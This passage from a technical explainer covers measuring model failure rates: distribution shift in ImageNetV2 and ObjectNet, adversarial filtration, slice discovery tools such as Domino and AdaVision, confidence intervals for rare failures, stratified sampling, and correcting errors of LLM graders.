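Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original images. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance can explain only about one point of this. Recht and colleagues also built two other test sets from the same candidates, and selection frequency turned out to matter a great deal:

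| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread as the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs of the same classes from the same website. Recht and colleagues concluded that models are less accurate on images that are only slightly harder. The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 was still puzzling, because its average selection frequency was slightly higher than the 0.71 they had measured for the original images.

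Engstrom and colleagues explained this by the way the researchers had matched the two sets, using coins as an illustration. If one pile of coins always lands heads, another pile is fair, and each coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those fair coins have the same record as the first pile, but only half of their next flips will be heads. Similarly, a Flickr candidate that nine out of ten workers selected was often an unclear photograph that happened to get an unusually high number of selections. This happened less with the original images because most of them had already passed a strict filter.

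In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that matching with n workers per image gives a set whose selection frequencies follow

n/(n + k) · (original distribution) + k/(n + k) · (Flickr distribution)

where k depends on the shape of the two distributions. In their illustration k is 4, so with ten workers, 29% of the new set would look like unfiltered Flickr candidates. With 40 workers, this falls to 9%.

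They then showed each image in both real sets to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were harder after all. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy were unexplained. They also found the bias in the original researchers' own data, where matching with five workers instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points.

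This is strong evidence that most of the drop came from harder images. The exact figure is less certain because it depends on a fitted statistical model, and a different correction left a drop of 4.6 points. The result fits Recht and colleagues' conclusion that models do worse on images that fewer people select. But it undermines the idea that ImageNetV2 is an equally difficult new sample on which models lose 11 points.

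Photographs with several correct labels may account for some of the same drop. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 24% of ImageNetV2 images have two correct labels and another 24% have more, and that models do best on images with only one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to images with several correct labels, which are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original. Workers may select a photograph less often when the labelled object is one of several, so this explanation probably overlaps with Engstrom and colleagues', and the two effects should not be added together.

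### Human accuracy and ObjectNet

A model's score of 80% is more worrying if people get 99% on the same images than if they get 82%. To measure human accuracy, developers should give people who didn't set the labels the same inputs and choice of answers as the model. *When does dough become a bagel?* mentions an evaluation of this kind on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which five experts reviewed both the people's and the models' answers. Recht and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs for which they had built a new test set. Models lost 3 to 15 percentage points on the new images, but people did about equally well on the hardest images from the original and new sets.

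Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to remove the clues that models get from typical scenes, such as a chair standing upright on a floor. They paid people to photograph specified objects in their own homes, and randomly varied the background, rotation and viewpoint they asked for. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. On those shared classes, models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than they did on ImageNet itself.

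In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) objected that ImageNet photographs usually show a single object close up, while many ObjectNet pictures show cluttered rooms. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images from the shared classes and tested models on only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points over the published results, and by 20 to 30 points over Borji's own tests on the full images. In the banana class, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. Even on generous assumptions, a gap of at least 15 points remained between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy.

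Borji also found some wrong labels, including one for a pillow and one for a skirt. Other objects were recognisable only from the text on their packaging, and some classes were hard to tell apart, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishcloths. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), a later version of the analysis, reports that many of the images are hard even for people. These findings come from looking through the pictures, so they don't show how often the labels are wrong.

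Barbu and colleagues reported human accuracy of about 95% from a pilot study. According to Borji, however, participants named the objects they could see in a scene, which is a different task from recognising an isolated object out of context, so the 95% is not directly comparable with the models' scores. The cropping results also suggest that part of the models' drop in accuracy is due to the test's design. Borji still considers ObjectNet a challenging and useful test, and the gap that remains after cropping supports that view.

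ObjectNet is more useful for finding the causes of failures than for estimating how often a model would fail in someone's home. Researchers can compare results by background, rotation or viewpoint, but the images include arrangements that are rare in homes, such as chairs upside down on beds. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) uses ObjectNet as one of five datasets to study whether adversarial training makes networks rely more on backgrounds.

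### Keeping part of the set unseen

Each time developers use a test set to choose between models, they risk picking one that happens to suit those particular images. Recht and colleagues separate a drop on a new test set into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the part of the old score that came from tuning models to the old test images. The distribution gap comes from differences between the old and new data, such as harder photographs.

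Each point that models gained on ImageNet came with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, or 1.01 (with a margin of 0.09) after Engstrom and colleagues' correction. The larger gain on ImageNetV2 may therefore not be real, but there is still no sign that progress on ImageNet was an illusion. If tuning had caused the drop on ImageNetV2, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because researchers had spent more years tuning them to the old ones. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount.

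This is reassuring about a public test with 50,000 images, but less so about 200 foggy pictures that a company's engineers study every week. The road-sign developers could put 7,000 of their images in an open part, whose errors anyone may examine, and keep the other 3,000 in a locked part. Someone outside the team would test the model on the locked part before each release and report only the score. The developers should keep all pictures of the same sign in the same part. If the model does worse on the locked part by more than chance would explain, the team has tuned it too closely to the open part.

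### What "distribution-matched" can mean

A test set can match the inputs from a stated place and period, at least on the properties that the developers thought to measure. Even this limited match is difficult to achieve. Recht and colleagues had detailed documentation of how ImageNet was made and still found its distribution "astonishingly hard" to reproduce.

A test set that matches last month's inputs may stop matching as conditions change. If fog rises from 2% of images in summer to 10% in winter, the road-sign classifier's overall error rate rises from 1.8% to 4.9%. Developers can calculate this in advance by reweighting the images they have already labelled, as long as signs are no harder to classify in winter fog than in summer fog. They can't do this for a new sign design that is missing from the sample. Reweighting also fails if the correct labels change. When doctors revise the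 definition of a disease, someone has to relabel the old cases.

Koh and colleagues mention a medical model that got worse when a hospital switched electronic record systems, and note that COVID-19 changed the mix of chest X-rays. Changes can also combine, and developers who check one at a time can miss the resulting failures. In a WILDS dataset of satellite images, models trained on pictures from before 2013 did much worse in some world regions than others when tested on pictures from 2016 onwards. These regional differences didn't appear in tests on pictures from the earlier years.

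Test sets also become outdated as the things they show change. Recht and colleagues used only photographs from ImageNet's original period in their new test set because cars and mobile phones had changed so much since then. This allowed a fair comparison with the original, but photographs that old would be a bad choice for testing a phone detector in use today.

The large drops on these three collections come from models released between 2012 and 2020, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that larger and more diverse training data helped most with natural shifts, but fell far short of closing the gaps. Newer models have trained on much more data, which may well include the public test images, so their high scores are hard to interpret.

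Researchers still use the collections. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), which studies whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, uses three of the WILDS datasets. But it lists 323,847 camera-trap images, while Koh and colleagues list 203,029, so results on datasets with the same name may not be comparable.

The developers of the road-sign classifier can avoid most of these problems by labelling a fresh sample every season and keeping an older one unchanged. They can compare new versions of the model on the old sample, and use the fresh one to measure how well the current version performs on what the cars now encounter.

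## Searching real data for groups of failures

A random sample of 10,000 images revealed the road-sign classifier's problem with fog, but rarer problems are harder to find this way. Suppose snow partly covers the sign in 500 of the day's 1,000,000 images, and the classifier misreads 40% of those. It makes 200 such errors a day, but a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about five snow-covered signs and two errors, too few to show a pattern. To find 40 errors, the developers would have to label about 200,000 images. They can avoid most of that work by searching for images that the classifier is likely to get wrong.

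### Adversarial filtration and ImageNet-A

The most direct search is adversarial filtration, which keeps only the real images that a chosen model gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues could build ImageNet-A this way because users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had already labelled or tagged millions of photographs. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph and removed it if either version classified any crop correctly. They used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that any mistake would be a serious one, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a confusion between two similar breeds of terrier.

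Classifiers usually score over 90% on ordinary photographs of those 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, so a quirk of ResNet-50 can't be the only reason most of the photographs are hard. After looking at tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues also described some common mistakes. Classifiers associated snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. One labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture showed no pumpkin. Observations like these suggest groups of images to test, which is a good reason to filter.

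The scores are harder to interpret. Taori and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy on ImageNet-A against its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and found a "knee" in the curve. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the accuracy expected from guessing among 200 classes. Among the more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on unfiltered test sets dropped less at first, but later networks were slow to close the gap.

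Filtering a test set for one model's errors makes it unfair to that model and to others that make similar mistakes. Suppose classifiers A and B each misclassify 10% of photographs, and half of their errors are on the same ones. Both score 90% on a random sample, but on a test set made of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. A set made of B's errors reverses these scores. Filtering also exaggerates progress. If a new version of A corrects a tenth of its errors and makes no new ones, it gains 1 point on the random sample and 10 points on the set made of A's errors.

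The same thing happened with SWAG, an adversarially filtered test of commonsense reasoning about text. According to Taori and colleagues, the best model scored 59% when the test came out, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new language model called BERT scored 86%.

Image models have also moved far beyond 2% on ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 86.6% over six test sets, including ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet, for a network trained on a huge collection of captioned images. If the other five scores averaged 90%, its score on ImageNet-A would be about 70%. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) still uses ImageNet-A as a test and describes it as images that standard models fail to classify, but that description fits the models of 2019 much better than recent ones.

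A score on a filtered set doesn't give a failure rate either, because the score depends on how strict the filter was. A looser filter would have let through easier photographs and raised every model's score.

### Choosing which images to label

Filtration needs labels for every image, and the fleet's images don't have any. Developers can instead use a test-selection metric, which ranks unlabelled inputs by some sign of likely failure so that people label the top of the list first. One such metric, DeepGini, gives each image a score of

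1 − Σ p(c)²

where p(c) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. If the classifier is 99% sure of one sign and gives 1% to another, the score is 0.02. If it divides its probability equally between two signs, the score is 0.5. This finds images on which the classifier hesitates, but it would have ranked the candle near the bottom because the classifier was so sure of its wrong answer.

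Distance-based surprise adequacy, or DSA, uses the network's internal activations instead. It measures how far a new input is from the nearest training example of the predicted class, relative to the distance between that class and the others. A high score means the input is unlike the training examples of its predicted class, or close to the boundary with another class.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods for selecting test inputs, including plain random sampling. The researchers used 13 networks that classified handwritten digits, film reviews or Android apps, or predicted steering angles from road images. Each method selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs. The researchers measured how many errors these inputs revealed, how well they estimated the network's overall accuracy, and how much retraining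 on them improved the network.

DSA was the best at finding classification errors. On average, 105 of the 125 inputs it selected were errors, compared with 59 for DeepGini. It was also the worst at estimating accuracy, with an average error of 73 percentage points, compared with 2 for random sampling, which was the best. Four metrics designed to estimate accuracy did worse than random sampling. Retraining on the inputs DSA selected reduced accuracy by an average of 0.28 points, while retraining on those selected by the best metric for classifiers, which favours inputs that activate neurons in new ways, raised it by 4.37 points.

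A selection method can find many errors of only a few kinds, so developers looking for new kinds of failure should consider the variety of errors as well as the number. Zhang and colleagues measured variety by grouping errors by their features and counting the groups. To check that the groups were meaningful, they retrained networks on 85% of one group. Accuracy on the rest of that group rose by an average of 67 to 87 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 16 to 32 points on other groups. DSA found the most groups on average, but not in every case. With one film-review classifier, its selections contained an average of 124 errors from about two groups, while random samples contained 18 errors from three.

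The study also tested five kinds of distribution shift: corrupted inputs, adversarial changes, data from later years, data from other sources, and a different mix of labels. The rankings mostly stayed the same, but when the mix of labels changed, a metric called cross entropy-based sampling estimated classifiers' accuracy best, with an error of 1.06 points compared with 1.59 for random sampling.

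The networks had at most about 19 million parameters, so DSA may not be the best choice for much larger ones. But the conflict between finding errors and estimating accuracy should apply to networks of any size, because a method that deliberately selects errors will make a network look less accurate than it is.

### Grouping the errors automatically with Domino

Once people have labelled enough images, developers can look for groups among the errors. Researchers call this slice discovery, where a slice is a set of inputs that share some property, such as snow on the sign. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used method that has three steps.

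First, Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content have embeddings that are close together, and a description such as "a sign in snow" has an embedding close to those of images that match it.

Second, Domino sorts the images into groups with a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several simpler distributions. Image i has an embedding z(i), a correct label y(i) and a prediction ŷ(i) from the classifier under test. Domino looks for the groups j that maximise

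Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(z(i) | j) · P(y(i) | j)^γ · P(ŷ(i) | j)^γ

where P(j) is the share of images in group j. The embeddings in each group follow a normal distribution. If γ were zero, Domino would group images only by their content. A larger γ gives more weight to the labels and predictions, so that snow-covered stop signs that the classifier takes for speed limits can end up in a group of their own.

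Third, Domino describes each group. It averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. For snow-covered stop signs, this removes most of what all stop signs have in common and should leave something like snow. Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases and returns the one whose embedding best fits the remainder.

To test slice discovery methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases with known weaknesses in photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. In some cases one kind of input was rare in training, in others a spurious feature was correlated with the correct label, and in the rest one kind of input had many wrong labels. Their method, Domino, found the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of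 cases, depending on the kind of weakness. But when the weakness was a spurious feature, Domino's mixture model did worse than a much simpler method that grouped images by their correct label and the classifier's answer.

Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the known groups, so when it finds none, that is weak evidence that a model has no groups of failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of security, and they advise developers to keep testing on accurately labelled, representative data.

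### How false groups arise

Slice discovery can also report a failure gap that doesn't exist. Suppose a classifier misreads 5% of 1,000 labelled stop signs, and its errors have nothing to do with the surroundings. A tool tests 200 descriptions, such as "next to a red car" or "in front of a hedge", each of which fits 20 of the images. A typical group contains one error, but about 1.6% of the groups will contain at least four by chance, so the tool should find about three groups with an error rate of 20% or more. If one of them is "next to a red car", someone will probably think of a reason why red cars confuse the classifier, even though they have no effect on it.

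The developers can test whether red cars matter by collecting 100 new images of stop signs next to red cars, without first checking whether the classifier gets them right. If red cars make no difference, the developers should find about five errors, and the chance of finding 12 or more is under 1%. If the true error rate is 20%, that chance is about 99%. They can't use the original 20 images for this test, because the tool picked that group for its high number of errors.

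A group can also mislead if the tool selects mostly errors to display from it. Suppose 500 images show a stop sign in front of a hedge, and the classifier gets 25 of them wrong, the same 5% error rate as on other images. If the tool displays 20 of the 500 and 18 are errors, a viewer will conclude that hedges cause errors.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw wrong conclusions from such displays. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images selected by Domino, by a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or at random from the model's errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below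 its accuracy on the class overall.

They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and only 51% of those were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Among the two tools' descriptions, those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% overall, so a group that looked convincing was no more likely to be real. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the tools' groups.

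The study was small and used one fairly weak model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Its results are still a strong reason to test every description on new images before acting on it.

### Searching with a person in the loop

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that checks new images throughout the search. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to find matching pictures among five billion from the web. It then runs the model on them, and the user marks a few results as passes, failures or off-topic.

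AdaVision then looks for more images like the failures. It takes up to three of the marked images, preferring failures, and blends their embeddings into one, q(i). It combines this with the topic's text embedding, q(t), to make a new search query:

q = [ sin((1 − λ)α) · q(i) + sin(λα) · q(t) ] / sin α

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The search closely follows the failed images when λ is near 0 and the user's words when it is near 1. A small classifier trained on the user's marks moves likely failures to the top of the results. When a topic yields no more failures, the language model GPT-3 suggests others, for instance by listing conditions that make a stop sign hard to see.

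Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision with 40 people who had studied machine learning at graduate level. Each spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same time with a version that searched only by the typed topic. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of them found at least two failing groups with it, while one person did with the simpler version. Some participants found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. Others found that ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, tended to answer "microwave" when shown a kitchen counter.

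The researchers also compared AdaVision with two versions of Domino on six ImageNet classes. For each group that a tool proposed, they collected 50 new web images matching its description and counted how many ViT-H/14 got wrong. The average error rate was 28.47% for AdaVision's groups, and 8.6% and 7.33% for those from the two versions of Domino. These averages exclude descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the class. Such descriptions made up 61.6% of those from one version of Domino and 33.3% of those from the other.

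Domino did much worse here than in Johnson and colleagues' study, probably because ViT-H/14 makes so few errors. ImageNet's 50,000 test images include only about 50 per class, and ViT-H/14 failed on about 11% of the images in the six classes. Domino therefore had only about six errors per class to divide into groups, which makes chance patterns likely. Some of Domino's groups were still useful, since ViT-H/14 failed on only 1.33% of the images found by searching for plain photographs of each class, although such searches probably return unusually easy pictures.

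AdaVision's advantage comes partly from its huge supply of images, but Gao and colleagues warn that web pictures may not suit specialised fields such as medicine or satellite imaging. They also warn that CLIP has trouble with complicated descriptions. Because AdaVision searches for failures, the failure rate among the images a user sees is higher than the true rate, so the researchers left those images out of the comparison.

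### Collecting rare cases from a fleet

Web pictures can suggest that the road-sign classifier has trouble with snow, but only images from the cars can show how well it works with their cameras and on their roads. Johnson and colleagues use a similar example, in which a company learns that its model misses stop signs in the snow. The company could send test cars to snowy regions or delay the launch there. If the description of the failure is wrong, the company wastes that effort and may make the model worse on other images.

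The developers can also collect images from cars already on the road. They train a small detector on the few images of snow-covered signs they have and install it in the cars, which upload the images it flags. Suppose it flags 80% of the day's 500 snow-covered signs and 0.5% of all other images. The developers then receive about 400 images of snow-covered signs a day, along with 5,000 other images. About one uploaded image in 14 shows a snow-covered sign, compared with one in 2,000 in the full stream. People label the uploaded images, the developers retrain the detector on them, and the next round should contain fewer false alarms.

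This works only for problems someone has already thought of. To find others, developers can upload images whenever something in the car's record conflicts with the classifier. For example, a driver may stop at a junction where the classifier saw no stop sign, or the classifier may give different answers for the same sign as the car approaches. Hendrycks and colleagues saw the second kind of conflict in pictures of a swimming alligator, where a classifier's answer jumped between unrelated classes from frame to frame. Such checks miss signs that the classifier misreads in every frame and that don't affect how the driver acts, such as a speed limit above the car's current speed.

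The detector may also miss the signs with the most snow, which would make the classifier look better on the collected images than it really is. The developers can check for this by lowering the detector's threshold for a day and labelling a random sample of the extra images. Snow-covered signs are also far more common in the collected images than on the roads, so the developers must correct for this before they include the images in an overall failure rate.

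## Estimating failure rates and comparing models

The number of failures found in a labelled test set varies slightly between samples of the same size, so developers report a range along with the estimated failure rate. For rare failures, the upper end of that range often matters more than the estimate.

### An interval for a failure rate

The road-sign developers found 178 errors in a random sample of 10,000 images, a failure rate of 1.78%. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate p̂ observed in n independent cases is

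p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

which here runs from 1.52% to 2.04%. If many teams drew samples like this and calculated the interval, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. The sample included only 200 foggy images with 80 errors, so the interval for fog is much wider, from 33% to 47%. Halving its width would take four times as many foggy images.

The formula works badly when there are few failures. For the five snow-covered signs with two errors, it gives an interval of −3% to 83%. If a sample contains no failures, the interval has zero width, which would mean the model is certain never to fail.

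The textbook interval can be unreliable even with large samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains a true rate of 0.5%. With 591 cases it does so 94.5% of the time, but with 592 cases only 79.2%. About 15% of samples of this size contain exactly one failure, and at 592 cases the upper end of the interval for one failure drops just below 0.5%, so the intervals from all of those samples miss the true rate.

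The Wilson interval avoids most of these problems. For x failures in n cases, it is

( x + 1.92 ± 1.96 · √( x(1 − x/n) + 0.96 ) ) / ( n + 3.84 )

This method gives an interval of 12% to 77% for the snow-covered signs. For the full 10,000 images, it gives almost the same interval as the textbook formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method, or a simple Bayesian interval, for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

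All these formulas assume independent cases. If the test images come in groups, such as 30 pictures of each sign, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) · c

where m is the number of cases per group and c is the correlation between results in the same group. With 30 pictures per sign and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 15.5, so 10,000 pictures are worth only about 645 independent ones.

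Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on maths problems made by changing the details of a few hundred templates. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the simple formula predicts that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. It actually grew by a factor of about 3.5, because each sample of 100 templates included much of the available pool, so scores varied unusually little between those samples. A version of the formula that allowed for this was accurate to within a few percent.

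Qiu found that the correlation between software tasks from the same code repository is small, typically about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much precision as about 26 tasks drawn at random.

### When no failures appear

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

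(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications in samples of more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the exact formula is easy to use, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives it for early medical trials. With ten cases, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%.

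Suppose a classifier makes no dangerous errors on 100,000 images. The upper limit is 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. That may sound reassuring, but a fleet that records 1,000,000 images a day could still have 30 dangerous errors a day. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n.)

Even a very large sample can miss a failure that matters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a test on 1 million conversations is unlikely to reveal. The chance of seeing it at least once is

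1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If the test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures per million conversations, 30 times the true rate. It would take about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once.

A new kind of failure may go unnoticed if it occurs only once in a test set. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect a new type of misbehaviour if it occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new types, they calculated that the audit could reliably detect only those with a rate of at least 2.9 per 100,000, or about 20 occurrences in the sample. The rule of three gives a lower limit, 0.4 per 100,000, because it assumes that someone recognises the failure whenever it occurs.

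Zero counts also make models hard to compare. If an old model failed 0 times in 100,000 cases and a new one failed 4 times, the ratio of their observed rates is undefined. Comparing the old model's upper limit with the new model's estimate would mix a bound with an estimate. Williams and colleagues instead use Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate for K failures in N cases as (K + ½)/(N + 1). This gives about 0.5 and 4.5 per 100,000. The ratio of nine is still very uncertain, so it needs an interval too. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, address the related problem of how to score methods that sometimes estimate a rare failure's probability as zero. Their scoring rule gives such estimates a finite score, and users can set a higher penalty for underestimating a risk than for overestimating it.

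*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding upper limits gives a total that is too pessimistic. If ten kinds of failure each occurred 0 times in the same 100,000 cases, adding their limits gives 30 per 100,000. But the sample contained no failures of any kind, so the limit for all ten together is still 3 per 100,000.

### Labelling more of the cases that are likely to fail

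One example of stratified sampling is drawing extra foggy images and then weighting the results by how common fog is in deployment. This can give a better estimate from the same number of labels if more of the labels go to cases that are likely to fail.

Suppose a chatbot's developers have a filter that flags 1% of conversations as risky. The chatbot fails in 5% of flagged conversations and in 0.01% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

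0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.06%

The developers don't know these rates and can afford 10,000 labels. A uniform random sample would contain about six failures. Its relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the true rate, is

√( (1 − p) / (n · p) ) = √( 0.9994 / 5.99 ) ≈ 41%

If they label 5,000 conversations from each group instead, the variance is the sum over groups of

(share of use)² · p(1 − p) / (number of labels)

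The flagged group contributes 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the variance of the estimate, and the rest contributes 1.96 × 10⁻⁸. The standard error, which is the square root of their sum, is 0.0143 percentage points, or about 24% of the true rate. A uniform sample would need about 29,000 labels to be as precise.

About 95% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group, where 5,000 labels will contain half a failure on average. There is a 61% chance that they contain none, and the developers would then estimate an overall rate of about 0.05%. A single unflagged failure would raise that estimate to 0.07%. Giving the unflagged group more labels therefore helps. The best split gives each group labels in proportion to its share of use times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its failure rate. Here that means labeling about 1,800 flagged and 8,200 unflagged conversations, which reduces the relative standard error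 to 20%. Developers have to guess the failure rates in advance, for instance from an earlier version of the model.

Skipping the unflagged group would be a mistake, even though failures are rare in it, because it contains about a sixth of all failures, including any that the filter's designers didn't think of. If 5,000 unflagged labels contain no failures, then by the rule of three the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 0.06%, which is as large as the chatbot's true overall rate.

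Similar methods can estimate how often a language model's randomly sampled answers to one prompt fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that importance sampling with 1,000 answers gave harm estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a model partway through its answers, use its internal activations to judge which unfinished answers are most likely to end in failure, and spend more of the sampling budget on continuing those. This method doesn't require training a second model to produce the failures.

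### When the grader makes mistakes

People can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so developers often use a language model as a grader. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it reports, and its specificity is the share of acceptable cases that it passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the grader reports failures at a rate of

sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ)

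Suppose the chatbot's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. If the true failure rate is 0.06%, 100,000 randomly chosen conversations contain 60 failures. The grader flags 54 of them, along with about 100 false alarms, so the measured rate is 0.154%, more than twice the true one. If a new version of the chatbot halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall only to 0.127%.

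The standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the formula above for θ:

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the calculation is (0.00154 − 0.001) / 0.899, which gives the correct rate of 0.06%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of cases that people have also labelled.

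For rare failures, this calibration requires a very large number of human labels. Suppose people label 1,000 acceptable conversations and the grader raises one false alarm. The estimated specificity is 99.9%, but the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.02% to 0.56%. The corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 0.15%. To keep this error to a tenth of the true rate, people would have to label about 340,000 acceptable conversations. Without the grader, they could estimate the failure rate to the same precision by labelling a random sample of about 167,000 conversations.

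It takes much less work to have people check only the cases that the grader reports. They would read 154 conversations and discard the 100 false alarms, leaving 54 real failures. The only other figure the developers need is the grader's sensitivity, 0.9, because 54/0.9 gives the total of 60 failures. They can estimate sensitivity from known failures, but the estimate will be too high if those failures are unusually easy to recognise.

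Graders in published work vary greatly in specificity. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. Checked against 164 labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. That may be good enough for measuring common failures, but a grader with that specificity would report a failure rate of about 3% for a model that never failed. The graders that Williams and colleagues used found extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. Even if all of these were false alarms, the graders' specificity on those replies would be at least 99.995%. That figure doesn't show how many failures they missed.

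*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge of customer transactions that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The judge reported no failures in one batch, and the paper points out that nobody can use such a result to put a limit on the true failure rate without separate human labels. If people had shown that the judge caught a fifth of individual failures, zero reports in 100,000 cases would give an upper limit of 15 per 100,000, five times the rule-of-three limit for a perfect grader.

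The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on the calibration set and on the cases it grades later. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one calibration set for several models depends on this assumption. If a new chatbot makes mistakes that are harder to spot, its measured failure rate could fall while its true rate rises. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to zero, because the correction divides by this number.

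An alternative called PPI++ starts from the failure rate that people found in the calibration set and adjusts it:

θ = human rate in calibration set + λ · (grader's rate in full set − grader's rate in calibration set)

The weight λ depends on how well the grader's labels track the human ones. With a poor grader, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. PPI++ doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, but the calibration cases have to be a fair sample from the model under test. A small sample will probably contain no rare failures.

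### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Suppose an old road-sign classifier makes 178 errors on 10,000 images, and a new one makes 150 on the same images. If the developers treat the two results as separate samples, the improvement is 0.28 percentage points with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.63, so it could be due to chance.

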